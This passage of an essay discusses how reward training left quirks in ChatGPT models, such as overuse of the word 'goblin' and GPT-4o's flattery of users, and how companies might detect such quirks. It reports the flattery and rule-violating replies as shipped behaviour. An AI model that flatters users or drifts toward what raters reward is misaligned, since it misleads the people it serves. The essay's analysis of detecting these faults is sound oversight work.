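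The essay is right about the spread, which happened in a widely used product. But Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it pursues paperclips by whatever means work, and the essay accepts that the goblin case involves no such agent. The goblins support the claim that training leaves odd traces in behaviour, but they provide little evidence that it instils odd drives.

Improve the News' *ChatGPT's Goblin Glitch Traced to AI Training Glitch* presents a more critical reading alongside the opposite one, that OpenAI caught a subtle fault and fixed its cause. The company was able to find causes for both quirks. It changed GPT-4o's instructions within three days of finishing the rollout, then restored the previous version in about 24 hours.

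The goblins were harder to remove. OpenAI first measured them in November but found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had launched, too late for GPT-5.5. It is also hard to tell how well the filtering worked on later models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Users' complaints don't show how often goblins still appear, because nobody knows how many conversations the complaints come from.

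The essayist David Oks offers a third reading in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* (2026). He argues that strange tics come with any kind of adaptive learning. If so, we should expect more of them, but most may be as harmless as a local custom.

The goblins were also partly predictable. Before OpenAI published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander came close to the real cause. He guessed that models trying too hard to write well become fixated on a few tricks, and that training had exaggerated some raters' taste for goblins. But as with ice cream, explaining the result afterwards is easier than predicting it.

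### Quirks without a name

The word "goblin" is easy to notice and count. OpenAI measured it because a researcher had already seen it and suggested including it. With GPT-4o, some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it.

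*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that most unintended effects of reward will be less conspicuous, such as a shift in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. It infers that such effects are probably much more common than the cases that become famous. This is plausible, but we cannot determine from the famous cases how many others there are.

Interactive composites are especially easy to miss. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of answers, and a quirk doubles that rate only when three conditions hold together, which happens in one conversation in a thousand. The word's overall frequency rises to just 1.001 per cent. By contrast, the use of "goblin" nearly tripled after GPT-5.1.

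Companies can search for quirks without knowing in advance what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses language models to find ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood worsened and to identify what ChatGPT did wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, eight consecutive replies contained almost the same follow-up question, which was harmless once but annoying when repeated.

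This search would be less likely to find quirks that people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which many users liked. It also groups its findings into common themes, so a composite quirk with no short description might be split among several groups, where each part would look like a separate minor fault.

Companies' choices about what to publish introduce a further bias. If they report a quirk only after finding its cause, every quirk the public hears about will seem traceable. OpenAI adopted a different policy in September 2026. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company now intends to publish cases of misbehaviour sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or mitigated them. It can still only publish cases that someone has noticed.

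A company could rely less on luck by checking every word to see whether its rewards favour it, instead of waiting for someone to suggest one. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that would take 10,000 comparisons, and checking every pair of words for interactions would take about 50 million. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the search would wrongly flag about 10 single words and 50,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in one sample of text and testing them in another, which would remove most of the false alarms. But a quirk that depends on a rare combination of features might appear too rarely in either sample for anyone to detect it.
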